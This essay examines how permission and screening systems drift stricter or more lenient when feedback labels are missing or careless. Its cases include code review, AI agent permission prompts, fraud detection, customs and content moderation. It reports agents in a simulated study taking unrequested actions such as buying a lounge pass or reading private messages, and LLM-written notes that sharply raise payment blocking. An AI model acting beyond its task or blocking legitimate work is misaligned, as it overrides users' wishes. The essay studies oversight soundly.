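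Growing trust can look very similar to habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

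Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality and could not rule out that the agents had improved. The drop in comments is consistent with both explanations, because reviewers also comment less when they find fewer faults.

Other usage data favour trust as the explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis as reprinted by The Greek Courier. Someone who stops approving each action and starts interrupting may be supervising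 the agent differently but just as attentively.

An attentive user can also approve something without knowing what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this, and 80 involved users who had let the agent run without prompts. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence. Without that evidence, an approval shows only that the user accepted the wording of the request.

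Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* lists irrelevant alerts, fatigue and habit as reasons doctors dismiss computer warnings. It cites an estimate that US clinicians dismissed about 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them inappropriately. On that estimate, roughly nine in ten dismissals were reasonable. A permission log could likewise be right most of the time but badly wrong about the few dangerous actions.

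### How careless approvals change the rule

In the upload example, suppose the user approves every prompt they don't read, but still refuses 80% of the uploads when they do read the prompt. The system cannot distinguish the two kinds of approval, so it records an approval rate higher than the user's real rate of 20%.

| Share of prompts the user reads | Approval rate in the log | Chance that the system ends up allowing the uploads silently |
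|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 28% | 39% |
| 75% | 40% | 67% |
| 62.5% or less | 50% or more | 100% |

Cautious thresholds protect users less when they approve some prompts without reading them. One design in the previous section blocks an action once refusals outnumber approvals by one, and allows it only once approvals outnumber refusals by five. If the user reads every prompt, this design has a 0.07% chance of silently allowing an action that the user refuses 80% of the time. If the user reads only half the prompts and approves the rest, the chance rises to 37%.

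The design that waited for a lead of three refusals before blocking does even worse, with its chance of a false allow rising from 0.1% to 73%. It asks more questions, which avoids false blocks when the answers are good but gives mistaken approvals more time to build up a lead when the answers are careless.

Asking a person more questions can make their answers worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's fatigue as increasing only with the cases sent to them, so the deferral rule affects the quality of the labels it produces. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) ran a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and found that asking about every action let more dangerous ones through than asking about 64–72% of them. A system that becomes stricter by asking more could therefore collect more careless approvals and later become too permissive.

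The cause of the fatigue affects which answers a developer should distrust. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish overload from too much work from desensitisation to a repeated alert. Overload would make all of a user's answers less reliable on busy days, while desensitisation would mainly affect answers to familiar prompts, even on quiet days.

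### Approving what they said they never wanted

Habituation takes time, but people's approvals can depart from their stated preferences within minutes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

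One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
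| Decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Decided on actions a model referred | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

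Before the simulated day, participants had also said how the assistant should handle similar actions. In the third group, 56 prompts were about unrequested actions of a kind to which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these actions. A system that learned from these approvals would begin to allow actions the same people had just ruled out.

The approvals might still have been sincere. Participants first answered a general question about buying an optional extra, and later saw a specific offer of travel insurance for $12. Yan notes that they may have reconsidered once they knew the details, and the study could not show why they changed their answers. A learning system couldn't tell either, because its log would contain the approval without the reason.

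The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share, so the number of prompts doesn't explain the pattern. The third group's rate leaves out actions that their rules had already settled, which could have removed the firmest refusals. But counting every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic allow as an approval would still give a rate of 60%. The way a system presents a choice may therefore affect approvals as much as the number of questions does. The participants had no real money or private data at stake, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts.

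### Correcting the agent after it acts

Even accurate approvals become misleading if the user later changes their mind and the system has stopped asking. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that kept written notes about each user's preferences. For example, an agent might learn that a user's favourite drink was Coke and later have to discover that it had changed to Sprite.

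The researchers compared four versions of the agent. One had no memory. Another asked questions before acting when a request was ambiguous and its notes did not help. A third learned only from corrections after acting, and the fourth both asked questions and learned from corrections. Each version learned the preferences of simulated users and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The study used 40 simulated users for household tasks and 20 for online shopping.

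| Version | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the version that only asked questions finished with a lower success rate than the one with no memory. Its notes looked complete, so it detected no ambiguity and rarely asked again, even though it was often wrong. Ou gave a similar explanation for why asking only in doubtful cases had not helped the permission gateway. Corrections after the agent acted solved the problem because they arrived whether or not the agent was confident.

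The shopping results were less extreme. The version that only asked questions still improved, from 34.4% to 56.0%, but remained about 11 percentage points behind the version that learned only from corrections.

Liang and colleagues also prove that, on tasks that seem unambiguous to the agent, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks if preferences change at least once and it never uses feedback after acting. If it instead corrects itself after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most one mistake per change.

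The experiment shows what happens when a system acts silently on old answers, though it is not an example of permissive drift, because the users' preferences really changed. The agents also got unusually good feedback, since the simulated users could respond to every mistake. A person can see immediately that a robot has brought the wrong drink, but may not notice an unwanted upload for months.

People often miss mistakes even when they are supposed to look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people do programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defective code still passed the automatic checks, participants fixed the problem in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

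That success rate, 39%, is well below the 62.5% that the upload system would need if it counted silence as approval. A user who is not looking for mistakes would probably report even fewer. The study also suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

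### What decides the direction

A system can become stricter about some actions and more permissive about others at the same time. It might block all edits to a settings file after one early refusal, yet allow uploads without asking because the user approved earlier ones out of habit. The overall share of actions it blocks or asks about could then stay the same even as its decisions moved further from what the user wants. Whether it becomes stricter or more permissive about each kind of action depends on the conditions below, and a change in one can outweigh another. For example, careless answers can make a system more permissive even if its threshold is cautious.

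| Condition | Favours a stricter system | Favours a more permissive system |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision yields no label | Blocks yield no label, while the system sees the results of allowed actions | Silent allows yield no label, while the system keeps asking about actions it distrusts |
| How the thresholds differ | The system needs less evidence to block than to allow | The system needs less evidence to allow than to block |
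| How reliable the answers are | The user refuses by reflex, or the system applies a refusal too widely | The user approves out of habit, in a hurry or without the relevant facts |
| Whether harm surfaces later | Harm from allowed actions comes to light, while needless blocks go unnoticed | Harm stays hidden, and the system counts silence as approval |

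## Fraud screening: blocked payments have no known outcome

A payment company usually learns which approved payments were fraudulent, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make, but it seldom learns which blocked payments were legitimate. As expected from the conditions above, these labels tend to make a fraud screen stricter. Fraud teams have years of experience with this problem.

### Where the labels come from

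| What the company does | Label it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the payment | A dispute, or silence | Disputes arrive late |
| Sends it to an analyst | The analyst's verdict | Analysts see few payments, mostly doubtful ones |
| Blocks it automatically | Usually none | The buyer may complain or may simply leave |

When a cardholder disputes a payment as fraudulent, the card system takes the money back from the seller. This reversal, called a chargeback, is the main label for allowed payments. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk posted in 2018 about fraud screening at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explains that a dispute may arrive a week after the payment or two months after it. A model due to launch at the end of December would therefore use data only up to the end of October.

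If no dispute arrives in that time, the company takes silence as approval and treats the payment as honest. This is safer for card payments than for an AI agent's actions, because cardholders who don't dispute a fraudulent payment lose money.

Analysts' verdicts arrive sooner but cover fewer purchases. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of an online shop where a model decides most purchases and analysts review only the most difficult, perhaps 5%. Their verdicts on these are a poor guide to what they would decide about the rest. A purchase also has to go through before it can turn out to be fraudulent, so an analyst who declines an honest one may never discover the mistake unless someone checks with the cardholder.

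When a system blocks a payment automatically, the best available label is often a complaint from the buyer. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on e-commerce fraud, recommends human review and a way for buyers to seek redress. Requests for redress would produce some labels, but only from buyers who complain.

### How false blocks build up

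*Beware of False Positive Accumulation* (Blevins, 2018) describes building a model to prevent chargebacks at the online company IMVU. When IMVU blocked a legitimate payment, it lost the value of the sale. Each fraud it missed led to a fixed fee, and too many missed frauds would have brought a penalty that Blevins calls catastrophic.

The model reduced fraud, but Blevins then saw that each successor would add its own false blocks to those of the earlier models and the analysts' hand-written rules. The company could see every fraud that the model missed, so it would train another model to catch those. Nothing in the new data would lead anyone to unblock honest payments, because the company could not tell which of the blocked payments were honest.

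In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 honest payments and 1,000 fraudulent ones a month. When it adds a new fraud model, it keeps all its earlier models running. Each model stops half of the fraud that reaches it and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest payments.

| Model | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Honest payments blocked per fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
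| Second | 250 | 990 | 4 |
| Third | 125 | 980 | 8 |
| Fourth | 63 | 970 | 16 |
| Fifth | 31 | 961 | 31 |

Monthly fraud losses fall from 1,000 payments to 31, so every model looks like a success, but together the models block about 4,900 honest payments. Later models would do better if fraudsters kept changing their methods, because there would be more new fraud to catch. The company could not tell from disputes alone whether fraudsters were changing their methods.

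Blevins is a single source and predicts the accumulation without measuring it. To measure it, a company would have to find out what happened to some of the buyers it blocked, or let some of their payments through.

The effect can reverse if a new model replaces the old one. As Manapat explained in the abstract for an earlier talk with the same title, a model that blocks a lot of fraud leaves few examples of it for training the next model. The new model then learns mainly to detect the fraud the old model missed. If the company switches the old model off, the kinds of fraud it blocked may get through again.

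In the later talk, Manapat described retraining a model after a year with the same features, method and amount of data. The new model did much worse in testing and in production. Manapat thought that changes in fraudsters' behaviour could not explain such a large drop and blamed the missing payments. A comparison between two years cannot fully separate those causes, but it shows why a team should not assume that retraining will keep a model up to date.

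### Releasing some payments at random

To address this, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's simplest version, the model blocks payments that score above 50, but each of them has a 5% chance of going through anyway. Each released payment counts 20 times (1 divided by 0.05) in training and testing, because it represents about 20 payments that scored above 50.

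This weighting gives the right answer on average. Let yᵢ be 1 if payment i is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. Let πᵢ be its propensity, here the probability that the company releases it, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the company does release it and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of frauds among the payments above the cut-off is

Σ Rᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ.

The average value of Rᵢ is πᵢ, so payment i contributes an average of πᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ, which equals yᵢ. The expected total is therefore the true number of frauds, including the ones the company blocked. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but the company must know every πᵢ, none of them can be zero, and chance alone must decide which payments go through.

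In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 out of 1 million payments score above 50. The company releases 5,000 of them, or one in 20, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 frauds among the 100,000, so the model's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 80%. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

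The releases also change what the next model learns. Without them, it would train only on the 900,000 payments below the cut-off, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. With the weighted releases, the fraud rate in the training data is 9%, the estimated rate before any blocking. The 1,000 legitimate payments among the releases represent about 20,000 that the old rule would have wrongly blocked, and the next model can learn to allow payments like them.

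In exchange, the company knowingly lets through 4,000 frauds. If it released only 0.1% of the payments above the cut-off, it would let through about 80, but it would then be estimating precision from 100 payments, and the margin of error would grow from about one percentage point to about eight. Blevins also considered random release the obvious solution, but found it hard to convince the person in charge of fraud protection that the company should sometimes let people defraud it.

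### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

The company can reduce this cost by varying the release rate with the score. Releasing a payment that scores 100, which is almost certainly fraudulent, costs more and provides less information than releasing one that scores 51, which may well be legitimate. Manapat recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises, perhaps to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. The estimated number of frauds stays unbiased because the company weights each released payment by 1 divided by its release probability.

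Manapat works through an example with four payments that went through:

| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the estimated precision of the current rule is 5/9. The company can use the same four payments to test other cut-offs:

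| Block above | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 100% | 83% |

Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the calculation is the same for millions. The company can use this calculation to test a more lenient rule as well as a stricter one, which wasn't possible with the bail records.

Very low release probabilities make the estimates unstable. A fraudulent payment with release probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated number of frauds. This addition is 19 when π is 5% and 9,999 when π is 0.01%. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very high weight entered or left the window.

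Repeated attempts cause a different problem. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, and the company should not count those attempts as ten independent pieces of evidence. Manapat suggests releasing or blocking the whole checkout session rather than each attempt. A permission system would need a similar rule for an AI agent that tries another command after a block.

Manapat's talk describes Stripe's practice in 2018 or earlier. *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (2024) describes a similar safeguard at the travel company Booking.com. The researchers fine-tuned their models on a control group of cases that the fraud system's decisions had not biased. The paper notes that fraud research often overlooks this kind of bias.

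Stripe now advertises that its customer Anthropic saw an 83% reduction in blocked legitimate payments. Any such figure depends on how someone decided which blocked payments were legitimate. Letting through a random sample of the payments that would have been blocked can provide an estimate, whereas counting complaints would miss buyers who left without complaining.

### When only inspected cases have labels

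Some organisations learn whether a case is fraudulent only if they investigate it. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) warn in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that if a model chooses which claims to investigate, it may fail to learn what fraud looks like, however many claims it processes. Investigators have to choose between the most suspicious cases and the most informative ones. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) also describes this conflict.

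The missing labels tend to make a fraud screening system too permissive about unfamiliar kinds of fraud. The same tends to happen in a permission system that asks only about actions it rates as risky.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested ways of choosing which card transactions to investigate. They used 12 million transactions from the payments company Worldline, covering 60 days, and assumed investigators could check 100 a day. The simplest strategy was to check the 100 riskiest. Replacing five of those with random transactions made fraud detection significantly worse.

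About 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find only 0.6 frauds on average over 60 days.

The researchers had more success when they assumed that unchecked transactions were honest. Each day, they added 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data with that label, which improved precision among the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. On average, about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, but the rest gave the model examples of ordinary transactions, which the investigated cases lacked. Precision was highest when the researchers added about 4,000 transactions a day. They suggest that adding too many made fraud too small a share of the training data.

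A permission system that counts silence as approval relies on the same assumption. The assumption worked for card payments because only about one in 500 was fraudulent, but it failed in the upload example, where the user objected to four uploads in five.

Random checks were more useful in customs. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all goods, so the researchers knew the outcome even for goods that their simulated system did not select for inspection.

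The system retrained every week and, after a short starting period, inspected 10% of imports. One version inspected only the goods with the highest predicted risk, while the other chose a tenth of its inspections at random. The researchers measured the extra tax each version collected as a share of the most it could have collected with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Share of imports that were fraudulent | Revenue, highest risk only | Revenue, with random inspections |
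|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the version without random inspections kept returning to the same importers, inspecting 410,949 items from only 1,392 importers. In the other version, the random inspections alone covered 8,744 importers and found about 2,400 frauds. One importer had declared 59 items, eight of them fraudulent, before a random inspection in 2017 exposed a fraud. The updated model then caught that importer's later frauds.

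Part of this failure came from real changes in trade. Some goods began to arrive from different countries, and a system that inspected only familiar risks collected few labels for them. The result is evidence that missing labels can stop a system from adapting, but it is not a clean example of a system drifting while the underlying risk stays the same.

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the comparison with a different model and added a fourth country, C. The best share of random inspections was 20% in C, 10% in T and zero in M and N. The small gains that Kim and colleagues found in M and N therefore depended on the set-up.

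The best share of random inspections also changed over time. In country C, inspecting only the highest-risk goods worked best until 2018 and then fell behind. A team that ended its test in 2017 would have concluded that random inspections were a waste. In country T, the model without random inspections eventually did no better at finding fraud than choosing every item at random.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

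Lenders similarly do not know whether the applicants they decline would have repaid. Reject inference is the practice of estimating these outcomes and adding the estimates to the training data. A simple version assumes that declined applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded details.

That assumption fails if loan officers used information that nobody recorded. Suppose 5% of accepted applicants with a certain score default. Officers declined others with the same score because their documents looked doubtful, and 15% of those would have defaulted. Reject inference would estimate the declined applicants' default rate at 5%, so the next model would be too lenient. If the lender instead counted every declined applicant as a defaulter, the next model would learn to repeat the old refusals, including the mistaken ones.

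*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, September 2026) tested a form of reject inference on payments, using data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In their system, a language model gives each payment a risk score from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments that score 4 or 5. Once a week, the same model proposes rules to correct mistakes near the cut-off, and a program tests the rules against past outcomes.

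Missed frauds are direct evidence for rules that block some payments scoring 3. The system has no direct evidence for releasing payments that score 4, because it blocked them, so it estimates their outcomes from payments that scored 3 and went through.

The researchers could check these estimates because their test data had an outcome for every payment. When they used the true outcomes, the system released the same general type of payment, but a slightly narrower range. It blocked 6.55% of payments instead of 6.08%, and its recall rose by 2.7 percentage points. The estimates had therefore made the system slightly too lenient, but they were close enough to be useful in this test.

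But all 16,140 payments in the benchmark, including 813 frauds, had already passed an earlier screening system. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether that system's blocks were correct or whether the estimates would work for blocked payments. A model can do well on the benchmark and still repeat all of the earlier system's false blocks.

### Learning from missed fraud

Tan and colleagues also measured how much stricter a system can become when it learns from its mistakes without testing what it learned. For comparison, they had each language model keep written notes and revise them every week, using the same evidence as the full system, including missed frauds and the outcomes of payments that scored 3. The notes went into the next week's instructions without any program testing them first.

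| Language model | Payments blocked without notes or rules | With untested notes | With tested rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 41.4% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 32.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 14.8% | 6.1% |

All the versions judged the same payments, so the higher block rates came from the notes. The notes helped the models catch more fraud, but reduced their precision by 12 to 20 percentage points. Conservative drift would produce this pattern on a fixed test set. However, the benchmark contains an unusually large share of fraud, so block rates would differ in ordinary use. The measured rates are also averages over nine weeks, so they do not show whether the models kept getting stricter.

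The tested rules came from the same incomplete evidence but kept block rates much lower, so missing labels did not have to cause a large increase in blocking. The models became much stricter when they turned their mistakes into general advice that nobody had tested on honest payments.

Even the tested rules accumulated over the nine weeks. Active blocking rules rose from 5 to 11 with Sonnet, from 9 to 20 with Opus and from 5 to 25 with GPT-5.4. Only the Sonnet version removed any rules, two in total. Once a rule starts blocking payments, the system no longer learns whether those payments were honest, so it removes a rule only if both the original evidence and later evidence count against it.

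The additional rules did no visible harm in this test. With Sonnet and GPT-5.4, precision was slightly higher than with the initial rules unchanged. The researchers could check this because they were replaying old payments with known outcomes. In live use, nobody would learn the outcomes of payments that a new rule blocked, so those payments couldn't be used to check the rule.

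## Content moderation: removals, human review and appeals

When an online platform removes a post, it can keep a copy so that a reviewer can later judge whether the removal was right. A payment company cannot check a blocked payment this way, because blocking it prevents the outcome that would show whether the block was right. In moderation, labels are therefore missing mainly because platforms receive far more posts than people can check. Reviewers mostly see posts that a classifier or a user has already flagged.

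### From a post to a label

Suppose someone posts a photo of an injured protester, and a classifier scores how likely it is to break the platform's rules on violent content. The platform automatically removes the photo if the score is high, leaves it up if the score is low, and sends it to a human reviewer if the score falls in between. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this two-threshold system as existing practice. The person who posted the photo can appeal if it is removed, and other users can report it if it stays up.

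| What happens to the post | Label it usually produces | What the labels miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | None, unless the author appeals | Wrongful removals that authors accept or ignore |
| Human review | The reviewer's verdict | Posts that nobody flagged |
| No action | None, unless a user reports it and a reviewer checks | Harmful posts that nobody reports |

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's version of this process, in which each user report or classifier flag created a job for a reviewer. Managers had to divide reviewers' time between enforcing the rules and labelling content to train the classifiers. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta, Facebook's parent company, combined several risk models into a single ranking score.

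Reviewers also correct classifiers that are too strict. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers normally clear millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter. Clearing a video is like a user approving an action that an agent asked about.

A platform can lose some of the labels that human reviewers provide when it makes review more efficient. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but the posts they see are less typical. In some communities, moderators also choose which cases to decide. *Venire* (2024), which proposes a system for sending some cases to a panel of moderators, warns that this choice could bias a model trained on moderators'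 decisions, but leaves measuring the effect to future work.

A shortage of reviewers can leave a whole category of posts without labels. Lykouris and Weng construct an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long as videos, so reviewing them prevents more harm, and a simple learning algorithm gives text posts priority. With high probability, no reviewer ever sees a video, so the algorithm has no data on videos and leaves them all up.

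If the same algorithm by default removed posts it knew nothing about, and 95% of videos were harmless, it would wrongly remove nearly all of them. Missing labels cause the error in both cases, but the default determines whether the algorithm wrongly keeps or wrongly removes posts. Lykouris and Weng solve this by moving one post at a time to the front of the review queue when the algorithm is still unsure about posts of that type.

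### How reviewed posts differ from ordinary ones

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NAIJAHATE*, measured how much an unrepresentative sample can exaggerate a classifier's performance. They trained hate-speech classifiers on about 4,000 Nigerian tweets, some chosen by keyword and others because an earlier model gave them high scores, so more than a quarter were hateful. They tested the classifiers on three sets of tweets, and the table gives the results for their own model. Average precision summarises how many flagged tweets are really hateful, over all possible cut-offs.

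| Test set | Share of tweets that were hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training sample | More than a quarter | 83% |
| Tweets that the classifiers scored highly | 50% | 89% |
| Random tweets | 0.16% | 34% |

The classifiers ranked in a similar order on all three sets, so a biased test could still help a platform choose between them. But the test would badly underestimate how many harmless posts the chosen classifier would flag.

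The gap exists partly because hateful tweets are rare, so even a low error rate on harmless tweets produces many false alarms. Ordinary hateful tweets also looked different from those in the training sample. About 92% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained one of the researchers' search terms, compared with about 6% of those in the random sample. A classifier can also be too strict about language that was rare in its training data. One trained on US posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because it contained a word that is a slur in the United States.

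No cut-off gave the researchers' model both precision and recall above 50%. If a platform had used it to remove tweets automatically, either at least half of the removals would have been wrong or at least half of the hateful tweets would have stayed up.

The researchers therefore calculated how much work human review would take. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. Moderators who checked the 1% with the highest scores, or 9,200 tweets a day, would find 60% of the hateful ones. They would have to check 92,000 a day to find 76%.

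At a rate of 0.16%, there would be about 1,500 hateful tweets a day. Reviewers would find about 900 of them in the first 9,200 tweets they checked, or one in ten, but only about 240 more in the next 82,800, or one in 350.

With the same numbers, hateful tweets would make up about one in ten reviewed tweets but only about one in 600 of all tweets. As with a deferral log, a platform that retrained its classifier on the reviewed tweets as though they were typical could greatly overestimate how common hateful tweets are. The classifier could then become stricter, removing more harmless tweets at the same cut-off.

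These estimates are uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so each one changes the measured recall by two percentage points. Twitter may also have removed some hateful tweets before the researchers collected their data.

### What successful appeals prove

Appeals are often the only labels for posts that a platform has removed automatically. They are a poor basis for estimating the total number of mistakes, because authors who appeal may differ from those who don't. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta (2026), shows that appeals can still be used to prove a minimum number of mistakes. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on a platform's records.

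Let F be the unknown number of removals that were wrong under the platform's own rules, and let R be the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, then

R ≤ F.

If up to a share ε of the reversals did not correct a real mistake, the bound becomes

(1 − ε)R ≤ F.

Suppose a platform aims for at least 97% of its removals in March to be correct. It removes 1,000 posts, so it can make at most 30 mistakes. Eighty authors appeal, and 40 of them win.

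The platform reversed 40 of the 80 removals that were appealed, and the other 920 removals have no label. If the platform decided every appeal correctly, between 40 and 960 of the 1,000 removals were mistakes, so the true error rate could be far from the 50% reversal rate. The platform still missed its target of at most 30 mistakes, because the successful appeals alone account for 40. If up to 10% of the reversals were wrong, at least 36 removals were still mistakes. The platform could have met its target only if at least a quarter of the reversals were wrong.

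The argument depends on four conditions:

- Each reversal concerns a different one of the 1,000 March removals. A March removal reversed in April counts, but a February removal reversed in March does not.
- The person deciding the appeal uses the same rules and evidence as the original decision. A reversal based on new context from the author does not show that the first decision was wrong.
- The platform has a realistic upper limit for ε, which covers mistaken reversals and any that break the previous condition.
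- The platform set its target in advance, for this group of removals, without basing it on the results of appeals.

None of these conditions is about who appeals. If few authors appeal, the bound is weaker but still true. It also holds before all the appeals have arrived, so if every reversal corrects a real mistake, the 31st reversal is enough to show that the platform missed its target.

The method cannot show that a platform is doing well. If only 20 authors had won their appeals, the platform might have met its target, or many others might not have appealed. A platform could also keep R low by rejecting valid appeals. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People choose which disputes to take to these bodies, so the figure is not a general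 error rate, but it suggests that internal appeals fail to correct some wrong decisions.

Comparing the share of removals reversed on appeal with a recent audit can reveal a problem with the audit or the records, but not that moderation has become worse. If wrongful removals rise from 3% to 10%, an accurate audit's figure will rise too, and the share reversed will still be below it. Detecting the decline this way requires a target fixed beforehand. EU law requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but not to set such a target, so outsiders have no target to compare the reversals with.

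User reports similarly put an upper limit on recall. Suppose the platform also missed 140 violating posts in March and removed them only after users reported them. At most 960 of its 1,000 original removals were correct, so it caught at most 960 of 1,100 known violations, or 87%. This limit holds only if the 1,000 removals include every violating post of that kind that the platform caught without a user report.

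A permission system could apply the same reasoning when users override its blocks. If a user reviews a list of 200 blocked actions and approves 12, at least 12 of the blocks were wrong, provided the user considered each approval and had not changed their mind since the block. The lack of a response to the other 188 does not show whether those blocks were correct.

Such labels help only if someone uses them to correct the rule. Meta keeps banks of images that it removes automatically wherever they appear, and it mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of them. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it had begun testing a tool that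 uses appeals to find the causes of repeated mistakes.

### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

During the second quarter of 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers from working normally. YouTube chose to let its automated systems remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

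The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) gives the number of removals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals.

| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Roughly half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
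| Videos reinstated | About 41,500 | 161,000 |

Authors appealed against roughly 3% of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled. This is consistent with more of the removals being mistakes. YouTube had also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have affected the results.

The 161,000 reinstatements equal 1.4% of the quarter's removals. This is only a rough lower bound on the share of removals that were mistakes, because some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in the first quarter. The data don't justify applying the 50% success rate to all removals, which would give 5.7 million mistakes.

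Many creators may have had little reason to appeal. YouTube did not issue strikes, which count against a creator's account, for most videos it removed without human review. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views.

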